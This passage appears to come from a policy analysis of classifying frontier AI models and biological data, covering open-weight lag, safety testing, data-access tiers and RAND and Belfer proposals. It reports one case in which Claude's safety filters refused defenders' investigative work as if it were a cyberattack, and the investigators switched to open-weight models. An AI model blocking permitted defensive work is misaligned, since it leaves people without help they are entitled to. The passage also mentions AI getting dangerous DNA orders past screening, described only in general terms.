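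Open-weight models could lag further behind closed models in biology if their developers leave dangerous data out of training. But Anthropic and OpenAI block access to much of their models' biology knowledge, so someone who can't get past the filters may already learn more from a weaker open-weight model that refuses nothing. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* similarly concludes that strong safeguards on a few closed models give little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models exist.

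#### A four-month example

Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January that gives serious biological uplift, and open-weight models lag closed ones by four months in biology. If officials classify the model the same day and nobody steals the weights, an open-weight model with the same ability will appear around 1 May. Classification will have protected the capability for four months, whereas the default term under Obama's order is ten years. If officials take six weeks to test the model and agree to classify it, the capability will be protected for only about eleven weeks.

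By May the company would probably have a better model, which officials could also classify. If they kept doing this, the most advanced capabilities would always be secret, but each would become public about four months later. They would also have to classify the models of every American competitor that reached the same level.

The example assumes that secrecy doesn't affect the lag, which may be wrong. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If Chinese developers do rely on American models' answers, taking those models off the market would slow them down. If the lag doubled to eight months, the protection would last twice as long. But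 if only one model were classified, they could still copy the others.

The lag also depends on decisions in China. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of hacking risks. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) says President Xi Jinping urged an audience in July to encourage open source, but it suggests that limits may now be necessary. Chinese limits on open weights could do more to protect an American secret than anything Washington did alone.

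Customers can quickly find a substitute when a model is restricted, as Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 in June showed. Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, and CAISI dates the publication of GLM-5.2's weights to 16 June. GLM-5.2 was weaker, but anyone in the world could download it.

### What secrecy would do to safety testing

Export rules already make it legally risky to share some biological test results with foreign colleagues. Bloomfield and colleagues argued in December 2025 that these rules, which are meant to stop the spread of biological weapons, may be increasing the danger because a company in a hurry may test less.

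A single evaluation can involve several such exports. A Canadian employee might write the questions, an American contractor might send test protocols to a British employee, and a European academic might analyse the results. Each exchange could need a licence, perhaps from a different department. The repair work can raise the same problem, because engineers may need to know what the model got right. Training only on public data doesn't avoid this, because the model can combine public facts into something new that the rules may cover.

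Bloomfield and colleagues give a good example of what foreign experts contribute. Researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain published a paper in *Science* exposing ways AI could get dangerous orders past DNA screening, and helped fix the weaknesses.

A company that plans ahead might have to wait for a licence only once, because the Commerce and State Departments can issue licences that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named people. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed response times for licences and the exemption for approved testers. Officials could grant both without weakening the controls on anyone else.

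#### Classified testing

Classification would make most of this worse, because it would also shut out Americans without a clearance. The most serious loss would be among the company's own uncleared engineers, who would struggle to repair a filter without seeing the transcript in which it failed.

But only cleared testers could use secret government information about hostile groups' biological efforts to check whether a model supplies the particular skill a group lacks. That would be a much more useful test than comparing the model with an average virologist. A government programme could also settle in advance who may see which information, so that researchers wouldn't have to guess whether asking a model about weapons breaks the law.

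A biological version of the filter that NNSA and Anthropic built for nuclear questions might provide some of both benefits. Biologists with clearances could write a similar list of warning signs for a company's engineers, while outside experts continued ordinary tests. Officials would have to classify only the most hazardous questions and answers, and could leave the model and its general results unclassified.

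### The best case for secrecy, and the case against

The case for classification is strongest before release, when a single closed model has a dangerous ability that no open-weight model comes close to matching. Four months of secrecy could then give DNA suppliers time to update their screening, health agencies time to prepare, and other developers time to check their own models. Judge Warren's worry about an irreversible mistake also applies to a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

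The risk of theft is another good argument for state control. A company can keep its weights off the market without government help, but it may not be able to keep them from a foreign intelligence service, as Anthropic acknowledged about Mythos 5.

Secrecy could also protect the record of a test for longer than it protects the model. Finding the questions that lead a model to a dangerous answer takes skill, just as picking out the relevant facts did for Morland. Even after open-weight models match the tested model, an expert's transcript could save an attacker months of work.

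However, secrecy is either unnecessary or ineffective against most of the people it is meant to stop. A beginner who uses a commercial model already has to get past filters, account checks and DNA suppliers. A state can train its own model or download one. RAND's researchers conclude, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, that well-resourced groups might be immune to access controls. That leaves a middle group, such as a well-funded terrorist organisation with trained scientists and no model of its own, which secrecy could delay until open-weight models caught up.

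The government would also lose information if it withdrew a model. Anthropic found its five worrying cases because the scientists were using a service that it could monitor. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that monitoring is much harder with an open-weight model, which people can run on their own machines. If officials withdrew the best commercial models, some of the users they most want to watch would move to models that nobody monitors.

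Defenders need capable models too. According to CBS News, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, its investigators found that Claude's safety filters mistook their work for a cyberattack, so they used open-weight models instead. Medicine has a similar problem. In August Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model. Vetted scientists can apply for access today, but they would need a clearance if the government classified the model.

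*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, an article by a bioengineering researcher in War on the Rocks, argues more broadly against relying on secrecy. The researcher writes that AI tools already beat experts at some design tasks but can't invent a new virus from nothing, and that nobody can make one without access to parts of the biological supply chain. The best defence is therefore much the same as for a natural pandemic, which means being able to counter known viruses. Vaccine research for this purpose depends on scientists sharing their work.

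Officials have a good case for classifying some transcripts and test questions, and a plausible one for temporarily classifying an unreleased model with a truly new ability. They have a poor case for classifying a model that is already on sale and only a few months ahead of the models anyone can download.

### Tiers for dangerous biological data

Another approach is to control the data from which a biological model learns. It is aimed mainly at specialised models trained on genetic sequences and laboratory measurements. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what a model could learn from them:

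| Level | Data | Main conditions for access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data linking viruses that could cause animal pandemics to traits such as the species they infect | Accredited identity, hardware keys and hidden watermarks |
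| BDL-3 | Data linking viruses likely to infect humans to traits such as how easily they spread | Approval for each use, inside a secure computing system |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that are more dangerous than the natural virus | Advance screening and the strictest identity checks, also inside a secure system |

Some experimental evidence supports the idea. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the researchers who proposed the tiers then trained it further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting their sequences. The data clearly affect what the model can do, but leaving them out gives little protection if anyone can obtain them and train the model on them.

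The proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. Congress creates an independent Pathogen Data Board, which writes objective rules about which viruses, measurements and quantities of data belong in each tier.
2. Before an experiment, the lead scientist uses the board's rules to decide which tier the new data will fall into.
3. An institutional or regional committee reviews the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The board reviews the most worrying experiments itself, and scientists can appeal to an independent body.
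4. Another scientist who wants to use data from the top two tiers applies for access and sends code to a *trusted research environment*, a locked-down computer system that holds the data. The data never leave it.
5. The system runs the code, and staff check the results before releasing them. If the scientist has trained a model on highly hazardous data, its weights stay inside.

Health researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, for patient records. Nobody has shown that they work for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply. They would also lift the restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a major outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

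The tiers are closer to Restricted Data than to the executive order on classification. They would depend on what the data are about, apply as soon as a scientist produced the data, and cover private laboratories in which the government has no stake. Unlike with Restricted Data, qualified scientists could get access without a security clearance. The tiers could still raise the free speech question that the *Progressive* case left open, since the government would be telling private scientists not to publish their own results.

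The rules would cover only new data, so existing public databases would stay open. They would also do little about a chatbot that explains laboratory methods it learned from textbooks, which is the kind of help most uplift trials have measured. The tiers are based on the assumption that a model needs measurements of how viruses behave to become dangerous. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, and if that approach keeps improving, the tiers will need revision.

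Related proposals cover the tools themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends tiered access, partly because checking users also makes it possible to oversee what they do. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose that each tool add a signed entry to a record that nobody can secretly alter, so that a DNA supplier could see how a customer designed a sequence. They consider the technology mature. The harder problems are who would run the system, how to share the burden fairly, and who would have time to read the records.

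### The RAND and Belfer proposals

RAND's strategy, published in August 2026, is aimed at attacks at least ten times as deadly as the Covid-19 pandemic. RAND (2026) lists nine measures and expects each of them to fail some of the time:

- Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example through vetted access and better safeguards for open-weight models.
- One extends the screening of customers and of the materials for making weapons.
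- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments.
- Three discourage attacks through early warning, tracing the attacker and a fast response to outbreaks.

The last group matters most against states, which might not attack if they expected the outbreak to fail or the victim to identify them. Guerra says that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but won't by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme. She wants “managed access and not blanket prohibitions”.

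This fits the evidence better than classification does, because officials don't need to know exactly how much uplift a model gives. Its weakness is that it needs a lot of cooperation. A suspicious person might ask one company's model a question, use a second company's model for the next step and order materials from a third firm, and only someone who saw all three could see the pattern. RAND also warns that some measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. Open-weight models create the same difficulty for secrecy.

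*Deterrence by Resilience*, also from August 2026, relies more on compulsion. The paper, from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends federal rules for models above set levels of computing power and biological capability. Developers would have to test for biological risk before release, watch for misuse afterwards and report incidents. A body such as CAISI would set the testing standards. A new federal office would oversee biological data, and access to the most sensitive datasets would be tighter. Companies that accepted audits could get tax credits or some protection from lawsuits.

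The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes that the government set safety goals and license private auditors to enforce them. This could make up for the shortage of government testers. But auditors that depend on developers for income have a reason to be lenient, so the plan would work only if officials were willing to revoke licences.

### What Congress could change

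According to the same publication, the United States has no comprehensive federal system for reviewing models before release, securing their weights or stopping a deployment. Biology also has no secrecy statute. Several proposals would give an agency more power over dangerous models or data, but most of them would not make anything secret:

| Proposal | New power | What it would make secret | Status |
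|---|---|---|---|
| The framework of Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King | A federal licence before deployment of the largest models | Nothing by itself | Published as an outline in April 2024 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls on using technology remotely | Nothing, though some foreign users could need a licence | Passed by the House in January 2026 |
| The Belfer Center's federal rules | Compulsory tests and incident reports | Nothing by itself | A recommendation, August 2026 |
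| Pathogen Data Board | Control over new pathogen data | The most hazardous data, except for approved users | A recommendation, 2026 |

The Remote Access Security Act would matter most for a repeat of the June order. It would strengthen the weakest part of Lutnick's legal argument, the claim that using a model over the internet can count as an export. The department would then face much less legal risk in restricting foreign access to a model, and would have less reason to try classification.

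Compulsory testing could make secrecy easier, even if its supporters wanted more openness. If every developer had to send its biological test results to CAISI, or let government staff run the tests, the government would regularly hold the kind of material that Obama's order lets officials classify. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring CAISI to publish its overall verdict on each model and allowing it to withhold only the details that would help someone build a weapon.
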